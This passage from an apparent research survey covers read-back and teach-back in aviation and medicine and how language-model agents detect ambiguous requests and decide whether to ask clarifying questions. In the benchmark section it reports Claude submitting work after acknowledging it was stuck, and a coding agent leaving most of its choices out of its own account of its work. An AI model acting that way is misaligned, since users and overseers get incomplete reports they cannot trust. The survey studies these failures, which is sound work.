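In most of a further 18% of the errors, the controller gave an instruction they had not meant to give, the pilot repeated it correctly, and the controller did not notice. One controller, for example, gave an aircraft an initial heading of 200 degrees instead of 050. Comparing the read-back with the instruction would not have revealed the mistake, because the two matched.

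When a pilot reads back an instruction, the controller learns what the pilot heard and can notice a mistake in the instruction itself. The pilot then learns from the controller's response whether the instruction stands. Cardosi and colleagues say the procedure checks both whether the pilot heard what the controller said and whether the controller said what they meant. Software could perform the first check by comparing two transcripts, and Chen and colleagues were trying to build software that does this. The second check requires the person who gave the instruction, because they know what they meant. Similarly, a user who reads "I'll delete the March backups" may realise that they typed the wrong month.

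Pilots are also warned never to read back what they *think* they heard and rely on the controller to correct it. If they are in doubt, they should ask. A guess read back confidently sounds the same as something the pilot heard clearly, and the figures above suggest that the controller might not correct a mistake. The same warning applies to anyone tempted to restate something instead of asking about it.

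Very few uncorrected read-back errors lead to danger. Chen and colleagues estimated that US airports have one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for about every 163,000 of these errors. The estimate is crude because they assumed one read-back error an hour on each of about a thousand radio frequencies for six years. But other safeguards clearly catch many errors, including controllers who watch where the aircraft goes.

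### Read-back and teach-back in medicine

Hospitals borrowed the read-back from aviation for orders and test results that staff give aloud. The body that accredits US hospitals added a step, according to Today's Hospitalist's *To prevent ordering errors one hospital is bringing read backs* *to the bedside*. The procedure then runs:

1. A doctor gives an order by telephone.
2. The nurse writes it down.
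3. The nurse reads back what is on the page.
4. The doctor confirms or corrects it.

Writing the order down before repeating it matters because the nurse then reads from the record that other staff will follow. A nurse who repeated the order from memory and wrote it down afterwards could say one dose and record another.

Within a team, the same loop can take a few seconds. In an example from *Tool*, a guide by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), one person calls out that a patient's blood pressure has fallen from 90/60 to 80/48. A colleague repeats the numbers, and the first person says "Correct". The colleague then knows that the first person has checked the repeated numbers. Without that reply, the colleague would have to guess whether the first person had agreed or had stopped listening.

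Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested read-back at three healthcare organisations. Laboratory staff who telephoned with critical results asked the recipient to repeat them. This exposed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%), which the staff corrected. Asking and repeating took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for every error caught. That is a short time to spend if the error could have led to the wrong treatment. If a caller missed a wrong repetition, as air traffic controllers sometimes do, that error would not be among the 29.

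Clinicians use *teach-back* to check whether a patient has understood a treatment, because repeating numbers is a poor test of that. *Empowering patients through effective communication* (Mahmoodi, 2025) describes how the clinician explains the diagnosis or treatment and then asks the patient to restate it in their own words. If the patient has misunderstood something, the clinician explains it again. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, teach-back is a demonstration rather than a display like read-back.

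The evidence on teach-back is more mixed than the evidence on read-back. In *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management* (2023), stroke patients who had received teach-back reported a better understanding of their medication after a week than patients who had not. But they did not know significantly more about their new medicines, and they were no more likely to take them as prescribed.

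Other results are more favourable. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (2026) describes three heart failure studies in which patients' knowledge improved, and in two of them the gains lasted about three months. In *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* (2026), 58 of 105 patients who received teach-back after surgery fully mastered what nurses had taught them, compared with 42 of 105 who received routine care. But a meta-analysis of adult patients and carers, cited in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (2026), found no consistent effect on knowledge and only low-certainty evidence for the benefits it did find.

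Part of the problem is that hospitals carry out teach-back in quite different ways. The studies also tend to measure what patients know days or months later, which depends on memory. A clinician could correct every misunderstanding during the conversation and still see no difference in what patients know three months later. The studies provide little evidence about how well teach-back catches misunderstandings, which is what matters to someone confirming an instruction just before it takes effect.

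### Do language models ground?

People had this problem with computers long before language models. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes Don, who has emailed Michael about meeting at a restaurant. Sending the message doesn't make the plan common ground, and if Michael doesn't reply, Don may phone him. A person who sends a request to a model also needs some sign that the model has understood it.

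In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) took conversations between people, including tutoring and emotional support, and had models write the next turn in place of one of the speakers. They counted turns that asked for clarification, acknowledged what the other person had said or asked a follow-up question. The models did these things less often than the people had, and tended to write as if common ground already existed. Training on preference data, which records which of two answers people like better, widened the gap. One plausible reason is that a complete answer looks better than a question to someone rating a single reply.

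Those models are now long out of date. In 2025, Shaikh and other colleagues followed up with *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, which used logs of people talking to assistants. Models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Some of the difference may come from their roles, since people go to an assistant for answers and expect to ask most of the questions. Conversations in which grounding failed early were also more likely to break down later.

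Counts like these measure how often a model behaves like a person who is checking, not whether it has understood. For example, a developer could raise the number of acknowledgements by training a model to begin every reply with "Got it", without making users any safer.

A correct restatement is also weaker evidence of what a model will do than of what a person will do. When a nurse paraphrases an order correctly, the doctor can usually assume that the nurse will act on the same understanding. Even people don't always do so, which is one reason air traffic controllers keep watching an aircraft after a perfect read-back. A model produces its restatement and its later actions separately. The restatement is in the text that the model works from, so it probably makes a matching action more likely, but it doesn't guarantee one. For example, a user could confirm that "I'll drop every number that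 appears more than once" is what they want, and the model could then write `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number.

A written plan has the same weakness if the agent can depart from it. The hospital rule about writing the order down first suggests a partial remedy, which is for the agent to read back the command it is about to run, basing its description on the command itself instead of the user's request. A description based on `dict.fromkeys` should mention that one copy of each number stays in the list, and the user who wanted `[1,3,4]` could then object.

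## Detecting that a request has more than one reading

Users can't check a read-back of every command an agent runs, so the agent needs to notice when a request leaves a choice open and decide whether the choice is worth asking about. Many attempts to automate the noticing are based on having the model do the task several times and checking whether the results differ.

### Comparing several programs

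Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) built this idea into *ClarifyGPT*, a system for writing Python functions. It has five steps:

1. The model writes a few test inputs for the request, and a script makes many more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the same request.
3. The system runs every program on every input.
4. If all the outputs match, the system returns one of the programs. If not, it groups the programs by their outputs, shows the model one program from each group, and has it write questions about what the request leaves unclear.
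5. The system adds the user's answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

Some programs written to "remove duplicates" might turn the list `[1,2,3,2,4]` into `[1,2,3,4]`, and others might turn it into `[1,3,4]`. By comparing the two results, the model can easily ask whether to keep one copy of a repeated number or none.

Mu and colleagues tried the system on 427 short Python tasks. It flagged 140 as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten programmers answered the questions, and GPT-4's pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes all the tests, rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. But the programmers hadn't written the requests and worked out their answers from the benchmark's tests, so part of the gain may have come from answers that revealed what the tests required.

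Programs written for a clear request often behave differently because models make coding mistakes, but ClarifyGPT assumes they will behave alike. Suppose a user asks for one copy of each number, in the order in which the numbers first appear. Nine programs use `dict.fromkeys`, and the tenth uses `list(set(numbers))`, which doesn't preserve the order. For `[3,1,3]`, the nine return `[3,1]` and the tenth will usually return `[1,3]`. ClarifyGPT would then ask the user about the order, even though the user had already specified it.

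Sampling more programs produces more false alarms. If each program has an independent 5% chance of a coding mistake that shows up on the test inputs, about 40% of clear requests (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would lead to a question when ten programs are sampled, because at least one program would contain a mistake. Sampling fewer programs makes it more likely that a reading will be missed. A reading that the model adopts 10% of the time will be absent from ten samples 35% of the time, and from three samples 73% of the time.

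*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) shows what disagreement between generated programs proves. Let *E* be the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output on a typical input, and *I* the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs. If only one output is right, at least one of two disagreeing programs must be wrong. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most 2*E*, so *I* ≤ 2*E*. Disagreement therefore proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, but it doesn't show whether the error came from the wording of the request or from the coding.

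Disagreement between generated programs is a useful warning that a request is ambiguous. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requirements make programs diverge more, both within one model and between models. But ClarifyGPT has no way to tell whether ambiguity or something else caused the disagreement.

### Testing a question before asking it

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, start from the other end. Their system lists possible questions first and then uses programs to test whether each one is worth asking:

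1. **Discovery.** The model lists questions about the request, each with two plausible answers, A and B. It repeats this over several rounds and merges duplicates until two rounds in a row add nothing new.
2. **Relevance.** The model drops questions that don't concern what the program must do.
3. **Resolution.** It drops questions that the request already answers. To do so, it must quote the words that support one answer and rule out the other.
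4. **Behaviour.** For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume answer A and three that assume answer B. The system runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. The question survives only if the stable outputs for A and B differ on some input.
5. **Selection.** The model picks one surviving question at a time, taking earlier answers into account, and stops when it judges that no more are needed or when it reaches a limit.

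In symbols, a question *q* survives the middle three steps if

Rel(*q*) ∧ Unres(*q*) ∧ Diff(*q*)

where ∧ means "and". Diff(*q*) is true if there is an input *x* for which *o*_A(*x*) and *o*_B(*x*) both exist and *o*_A(*x*) ≠ *o*_B(*x*). Here *o*_A(*x*) is the stable output of the programs for answer A, and *o*_B(*x*) is the same for B.

For the request "remove duplicates from a list of integers", the checks might go like this:

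| Candidate question | Relevant? | Still open? | Do outputs differ? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the code include comments? | No | | | Dropped |
| Are the items integers or text? | Yes | No, the request says integers | | Dropped |
| Does a number that appears three times count as one duplicate or two? | Yes | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Should one copy of a repeated number stay, or none? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |

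Suppose that, for the last question, the three programs for "one copy" return `[1,2,3,4]`, `[1,2,3,4]` and, because of a bug, `[1,2,3]`. The programs for "none" all return `[1,3,4]`. The stable outputs, `[1,2,3,4]` and `[1,3,4]`, differ, so the question is kept. The buggy program has no effect because the other two return the same output. If each program again has a 5% chance of a mistake, two or more of the three would be faulty only 0.7% of the time, and they would also have to return the same wrong output to cause a false alarm.

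The choice of inputs matters too. Keeping the original order and sorting the result give the same output for `[1,2,3,2,4]`, but different outputs for `[3,1,3]`. If the readings give the same output on every shared input, the system drops a question it should have asked.

### How well CONTRA chooses its questions

Fang and colleagues tested the system on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), whose unclear tasks are clear ones with details removed. They used 419 unclear tasks and 80 fully specified ones, with at most five questions per task. Each unclear task comes with a list of the questions a model ought to ask, and GPT-4o judged whether the questions asked matched that list. Three measures describe the results:

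- **Precision** is the share of the questions asked that were needed.
- **Recall** is the share of the needed questions that the system asked.
- **F1** combines them as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. It is high only if both are high.

A model that asks one safe question and stops can have excellent precision but poor recall. GPT-5.5 came close to this when prompted directly to ask a question or write the code. Its precision was 59.32%, but it missed about 85 of every 100 needed questions, for a recall of 15.12% and an F1 of 24.10%. With CONTRA, its precision fell to 50.15%, but its recall rose to 36.72% and its F1 to 42.39%.

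The averages for four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.61% | 19.28% | 25.30% |
| Ask-or-Assume (a second agent reviews whether to ask) | 33.02% | 23.60% | 27.32% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.59% | 28.29% | 20.37% |
| CONTRA | 45.42% | 38.01% | 41.20% |

GPT-4o judged about five in six of ClarifyGPT's questions unnecessary. CONTRA did much better, but more than half its questions were still judged unnecessary, and it failed to ask 62% of the needed ones. A real user might have found some of the "unnecessary" questions useful. Several of the researchers who built the benchmark also built CONTRA.

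Using GPT-5-mini, Fang and colleagues removed one check at a time. Precision fell from 36.20% to 26.46% without the resolution check, which tests whether the request already contains the answer, and to 28.04% without the behaviour check, which runs programs. The resolution check therefore helps precision at least as much as the behaviour check. Removing the behaviour check also raised recall from 34.56% to 38.88%, so that check had discarded some needed questions.

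Better questions improved the final code only slightly. GPT-5.5's pass@1 on the unclear tasks rose from 62.50% with direct prompting to 64.63% with CONTRA, even though its recall more than doubled. Perhaps the model would have guessed many of the answers correctly anyway, or the tests didn't depend on them.

The checks take a lot of computation because each question that reaches the behaviour check needs six programs. A faster version picks a question first and checks only that one. With GPT-5.5, this version ran 96% fewer checks with little change in F1, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 fell from 50.49% to 35.7%.

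Fang and colleagues also made a plugin for Claude Code that checks the agent's finished code for choices that the request left open. In one demonstration, a developer asked for support for the Brotli compression format in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent wrote code that advertised support for every format that an underlying library could handle, including one the developer hadn't mentioned. The plugin reported this choice and supplied a test that passed on the agent's version but failed on a version that added only Brotli. In 40 tasks from real repositories, the plugin reported 262 decisions, 116 of which the agent had left out of its own account of its work. This review comes too late for irreversible actions, but it suits unreleased code.

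### Asking when more than one option remains

Neither ClarifyGPT nor CONTRA comes with a limit on how often it will wrongly go ahead. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can supply one under certain conditions. It turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a planner for robots. Their example is a robot that someone has told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. With a target of 85%, the procedure is:

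1. Before using the robot, the researchers collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each.
2. For each example, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the correct option unlikely.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number 341, because (400 + 1) × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Call this score *q*.
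4. In a new situation, the model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
5. The system keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose *q* is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to remain. If the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal bowl, both remain and the robot asks. If it assigns 0.9 to the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead.

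If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The correct option is in the set if that score is no higher than number 341, and the chance of this is at least 341 ÷ 401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues also tighten the cut-off slightly, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular 400 examples they collected.

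The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because poor probabilities lead to larger sets and more questions. In a kitchen task, GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last options on the list, regardless of what they were. It still met the 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

The main assumption is that new situations resemble the examples. The person must also answer correctly, the text given to the model must describe the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the step. Even then, the 85% target is an average over all situations, so a robot could meet it and still get every request about bowls wrong if such requests were rare. Meeting a target can also take many questions. When a robot arm sorted food according to a person's preferences, using KnowNo raised its success rate from 38% to 74%, but the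 robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, later tried to reduce the number of questions by training a small model with a penalty for leaving a wrong option in the set alongside the correct one. At a 95% target, the model needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. In a setting with different objects and a different layout, where the guarantee no longer applied, it completed 98.1% of 80 tasks correctly with help.

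*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a related technique to agents that operate phones. One model gives each proposed action a risk score, and labelled examples are used to set the score above which the agent must stop. A second model then recommends asking the user, reconsidering or giving up. At a setting of 1%, the formula limits the harmful actions the agent takes by itself to an average of at most 1% of all *proposed* actions. The paper describes this limit as 1% of the actions the agent takes by itself, but if the agent carries out only half of its proposals, as many as 2% of the actions it takes could be harmful.

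Calibrating each step separately may also miss errors that build up over a long task, so *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) calibrates on whole agent runs.

The requirement that new cases resemble old ones is easy to break. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets and changed only how the models ran, by adjusting the randomness of their output or storing their parameters less precisely. A check made under the original settings substantially overstated the models' reliability under the new ones. A coding agent faces larger changes whenever its developer releases a new model or its users start a different kind of project.

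### Weighing a question against a mistake

How unsure a model is doesn't settle whether it should ask, because some mistakes matter much more than others. Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. The value of a question is

VoI(*q*) = *V*_after(*q*) − *V*_now

where *V*_now is the expected value of the best action available now, and *V*_after(*q*) is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The agent should ask if VoI(*q*) is greater than the cost of asking. Put in terms of losses, it should ask when the expected loss that the answer would avoid is greater than the cost of the question.

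Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread a request, and the user's answer to a question would settle the matter. If the agent is about to email everyone on a list, a mistake might be 100 times as bad for the user as having to answer the question. If it is about to show the user a list that they can easily check, a mistake might be twice as bad.

| | Mistake costs 100 | Mistake costs 2 |
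|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from acting now | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Cost of asking first | 1 | 1 |
| Better choice | Ask | Act |

The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule based only on confidence would treat them the same. Asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a misreading exceeds the trouble caused by the question divided by the trouble caused by the mistake. That threshold is 1% for the email and 50% for the list. If there are only two readings and the agent acts on the likelier one, it has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so asking about the list is never worthwhile. *CASEL* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent's individual actions, weighting the chance of an error by its consequences.

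A clarifying question isn't worth asking if every answer would lead to the same action, even if the agent would learn a lot from it. CONTRA's behaviour check screens out such questions by rejecting those where both answers produce the same program. But it doesn't measure how much a difference matters, so a question about a trivial formatting choice would pass as easily as one about whether to delete data.

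*CAPTURE* (2026) derives a rule for deciding whether to ask a question when the user might answer wrongly. The agent should ask only if its chance of error exceeds the chance of a wrong answer plus the harm of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm of a mistake. In the email example, if users answer wrongly 10% of the time, the threshold rises from 1% to 11%, so a 20% chance of misreading still justifies the question. If users answered wrongly 20% of the time, the threshold would be 21%, and the question would no longer be worth asking.

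If the user can correct the agent afterwards, acting is also a way to find out what they want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) counts this information as part of the value of acting. In one comparison, the paper's system was the only one that asked for less clarification overall when simulated users could correct its answers. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

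A mistake is easy to correct only if the user notices it. The estimated harm from a wrong list may be 2 if the user spots the error immediately and far higher if they build on the list for a week, as the failures in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests suggest. The estimate should therefore include the chance that nobody notices the mistake.

The probabilities are an even weaker point. Dong and colleagues get them by prompting the model to estimate how likely each possible intent is. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions, so these estimates can be useful. But if the model gives the correct reading a probability of zero, the rule will not recommend asking about it, however high the stakes.

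### Misreadings that every sample shares

The methods in this section work only if the right reading appears among the sampled programs, the listed questions, the robot's options or the possible intents. Comparing samples is the method most likely to fail because the right reading is missing. If a model writes `dict.fromkeys` in all ten samples, the programs agree and ClarifyGPT doesn't generate a clarifying question. The user who wanted `[1,3,4]` gets the wrong list, and the agreement makes it look more trustworthy.

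Programs that a model writes for the same request often agree even when they are wrong. Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of Python tasks, with ten programs per task. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in one set and 66% in the other. In the remaining third, the programs agreed on the tested inputs even though at least some of their outputs were wrong. With GPT-4o, raising the number of programs from ten to fifty increased the detection rate from about 70% to about 80%. Many of these errors were probably coding mistakes, but the method would also miss a misreading that all the programs shared. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of an agent that always takes "clean up" the data to mean deleting rows with missing values. It describes such silent assumptions as the most common failure when a model has only one turn to respond.

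Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions and looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A detector based on disagreement between samples did no better than chance at finding the repeated errors.

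A second model can help with factual errors. When one of the models in that study kept repeating a wrong answer, a larger model from a different developer consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of those questions. A second model may help less with misreadings, because models from different developers can learn the same conventional reading of a phrase. When Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function, all three made the same choice about very large integers.

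CONTRA has the model write programs for both answers instead of relying on samples to disagree by chance, so it can reveal the choice between keeping one copy and keeping none even if the model would always keep one by default. But the model still has to generate the question. Before the final selection step, the questions that passed all of CONTRA's checks covered only 50.16% of the needed ones, on average across the four models. KnowNo's extra option, "an option not listed here", is another partial safeguard, but it leads to a question only if the model gives it enough probability.

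## When models ask and when they assume

A model may be able to recognise an unclear request and still not ask about it. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Most benchmarks for unclear requests follow the same recipe:

1. Researchers take a task that has a complete description and a set of tests.
2. They remove some of the information.
3. They give the incomplete task to a model, and the missing information to a simulated user, which is usually another language model.
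4. They check whether the model asks for what is missing and whether its work passes the tests.

One task in *ClarifyCodeBench* has the instruction "Output the square of A + B". If A is 2 and B is 3, the answer is 25 if this means (A + B)² and 7 if it means A² + B. The model must either ask one question or write the code.

*Ambig-SWE*, by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), applies the method to bug reports from real software projects. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), hides several gaps in each task, and an agent discovers most of them only after it has started work. *LHAW* covers long tasks in office work, software repair and online tool use.

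| Benchmark | Tasks | What is missing | How the simulated user replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClarifyCodeBench* | 419 programming puzzles | One to three details | Answers questions on a set list; otherwise replies that the request is clear on that point |
| *Ambig-SWE* | 500 bug reports | Most of the detail | Answers anything that the full report covers |
| *HiL-Bench* | 300 database and software tasks | Three to five "blockers" (missing, ambiguous or contradictory information) | Answers questions about a blocker; otherwise replies "irrelevant question" |
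| *LHAW* | 285 versions of long tasks | One or two pieces of information | Answers only about the removed pieces |

A useful way to compare results is the share of the lost performance that asking recovers:

(*S*_ask − *S*_hidden) ÷ (*S*_full − *S*_hidden)

Here *S*_full is the success rate with the complete description, *S*_hidden the rate with the incomplete one and nobody to ask, and *S*_ask the rate with the incomplete one and a user to ask. In *LHAW*'s tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's rates were 100%, 47% and 78%, so asking recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points lost, or 58%.

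### How often models asked

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, a model needed to ask 1.65 questions per task on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, GPT-5 asked 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54, though not always the right ones. When one detail was missing, the best model asked for it in 30% of tasks, and when two were missing, the best model asked for both in only 8%. More reasoning didn't help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with extended reasoning switched on, perhaps because it settled on an interpretation while reasoning.

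The models in *Ambig-SWE* almost never asked clarifying questions unless their instructions encouraged it. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened bug reports when told that it could ask if anything was unclear. That fell to 18% when it was told that asking was critical to success, and it asked needlessly on only 3% of the complete reports. But the same strong instruction made Llama 3.1 70B ask questions on more than 90% of both kinds of report, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed any that an agent asked later, after reading the code.

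*HiL-Bench* shows the largest losses. Its scores are the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
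| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These scores are low partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each of four blockers has only a 13% chance of asking about all four. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. The benchmark therefore shows how models behave when guessing rarely works, but gives little evidence of how often such tasks come up in ordinary use.

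The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude sometimes noticed but didn't act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. An agent like this needs to learn to act on its doubts, and better detection of ambiguity wouldn't teach it to do that.

In *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in 97% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any in the software repair tasks. The share of tool-use tasks solved rose by 32 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they could ask a user, but Claude asked in only 73% of its attempts and asked fewer questions each time.

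### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user knows the answer, gives it immediately and never gets annoyed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real person. Real users may need time to find the answer, or may not have thought about the matter.

A benchmark's fixed list of questions can also omit sensible ones that a model might ask. When a model asks such a question in *ClarifyCodeBench*, the reply is that the request is clear on that point, which may be false and could mislead the model.

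Removing information from a request doesn't necessarily make it resemble the unclear requests that people write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened bug reports with real ones that experts had judged unclear, and the real ones contained more code, error messages and links. *LHAW* also found that vague wording can be harder for agents than missing information. An agent may notice when a request doesn't mention a file, but if the request mentions "the file" without saying which, the agent may confidently pick the wrong one.

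Some failures that look like misunderstandings may be ordinary coding mistakes. One task in *ClarifyCodeBench* is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given text, so `ABC` should give `ABCBA`. When the researchers removed that example, a model produced `ABCCBA`. They attributed the error to the missing example, but the request still specified the *shortest* palindrome.

A model may also have seen the missing details in training. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug reports behind *Ambig-SWE*, because leading models had memorised many of its problems. A model that has memorised the original report has less need to ask, so tests based on that set may make guessing look better than it is.

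### When a question comes too late

Suppose an agent preparing a quarterly report spends 30 steps building a table for calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. An early question would have saved that work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. In 84 *LHAW* tasks, they prevented the agents from asking and instead supplied the missing information in a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that a fully informed agent would need.

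They expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits itself, and wrote this as

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

where *V*(*t*) is the value of an answer at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. The formula is too strict if read literally. If the agent's very first action depends on the missing information, *C*(*t*) is already 1 and the answer should be worthless, although one action is usually easy to redo.

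The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means the request didn't make clear what to produce, and "input" means it didn't say which data or files to use.

| Missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
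| Goal, software repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, software repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between the 10% and 30% marks. These tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% mark nearly always meant the first step. Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none holds for information about inputs in the tool-use tasks (25% against 33% with no answer), but not for software repair, where even an answer at the 90% mark was much better than none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

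Late answers also waste work. In office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% mark to 21.7% when it came at the 90% mark. In software repair, the average number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. The agent may still have learned something useful from some of them.

Gulati and colleagues then let three models ask questions at any point in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

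Many gaps become visible only during the work, so a model can't resolve them all by asking questions at the start. On *HiL-Bench* database requests, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the blockers when it could read the request but not inspect the database, and 61% when it could do both. An agent probably does best to confirm the goal first, then explore without changing anything, and ask about a gap before doing work that depends on it. The Claude Sonnet models did something like this in *Ambig-SWE*, reading the code before asking roughly four questions per task. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from its questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

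These experiments measured success and wasted steps but not harm. An agent that realises only at the last moment that it may have the wrong mailing list should still ask before it sends the email.

### Training models to ask

Agents have had little reason to learn to ask. Trinh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer that the agent checked with the user. When they trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, they added 0.3 points to its reward for each question about a blocker and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had uncovered.

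Counting only the points for individual questions, a relevant question earns 0.3 and an irrelevant one loses 0.1, so a question with probability *p* of being relevant is worth asking if 0.3*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*), or *p* > 25%. The reward therefore encourages a model to ask some questions it thinks are probably irrelevant. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and training on software tasks improved its questions about databases, so it had evidently learned something that applies to more than one kind of task.

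A relevant question is no use if the user can't answer it. Someone who reports a bug can usually paste an error message, but may have no idea in what order the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to write questions before a separate agent started coding. Their reward had four parts, each between 0 and 1:

1. **New information.** The share of questions that the bug report doesn't already answer.
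2. **Variety.** The share of questions that aren't generic or repetitive.
3. **Answerability.** The share of questions that the full bug report answers.
4. **Relevance.** The average importance of the kinds of information requested.

The final reward was the average of the four scores. A set of questions that failed one check received nothing and wasn't scored on the later ones, so the model couldn't earn points for answerability by asking for information already in the report. To set the weights for relevance, the researchers removed different kinds of information from bug reports and estimated how much each mattered to success. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, seemed to matter most, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

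They tested the result on 250 shortened reports:

| Who wrote the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

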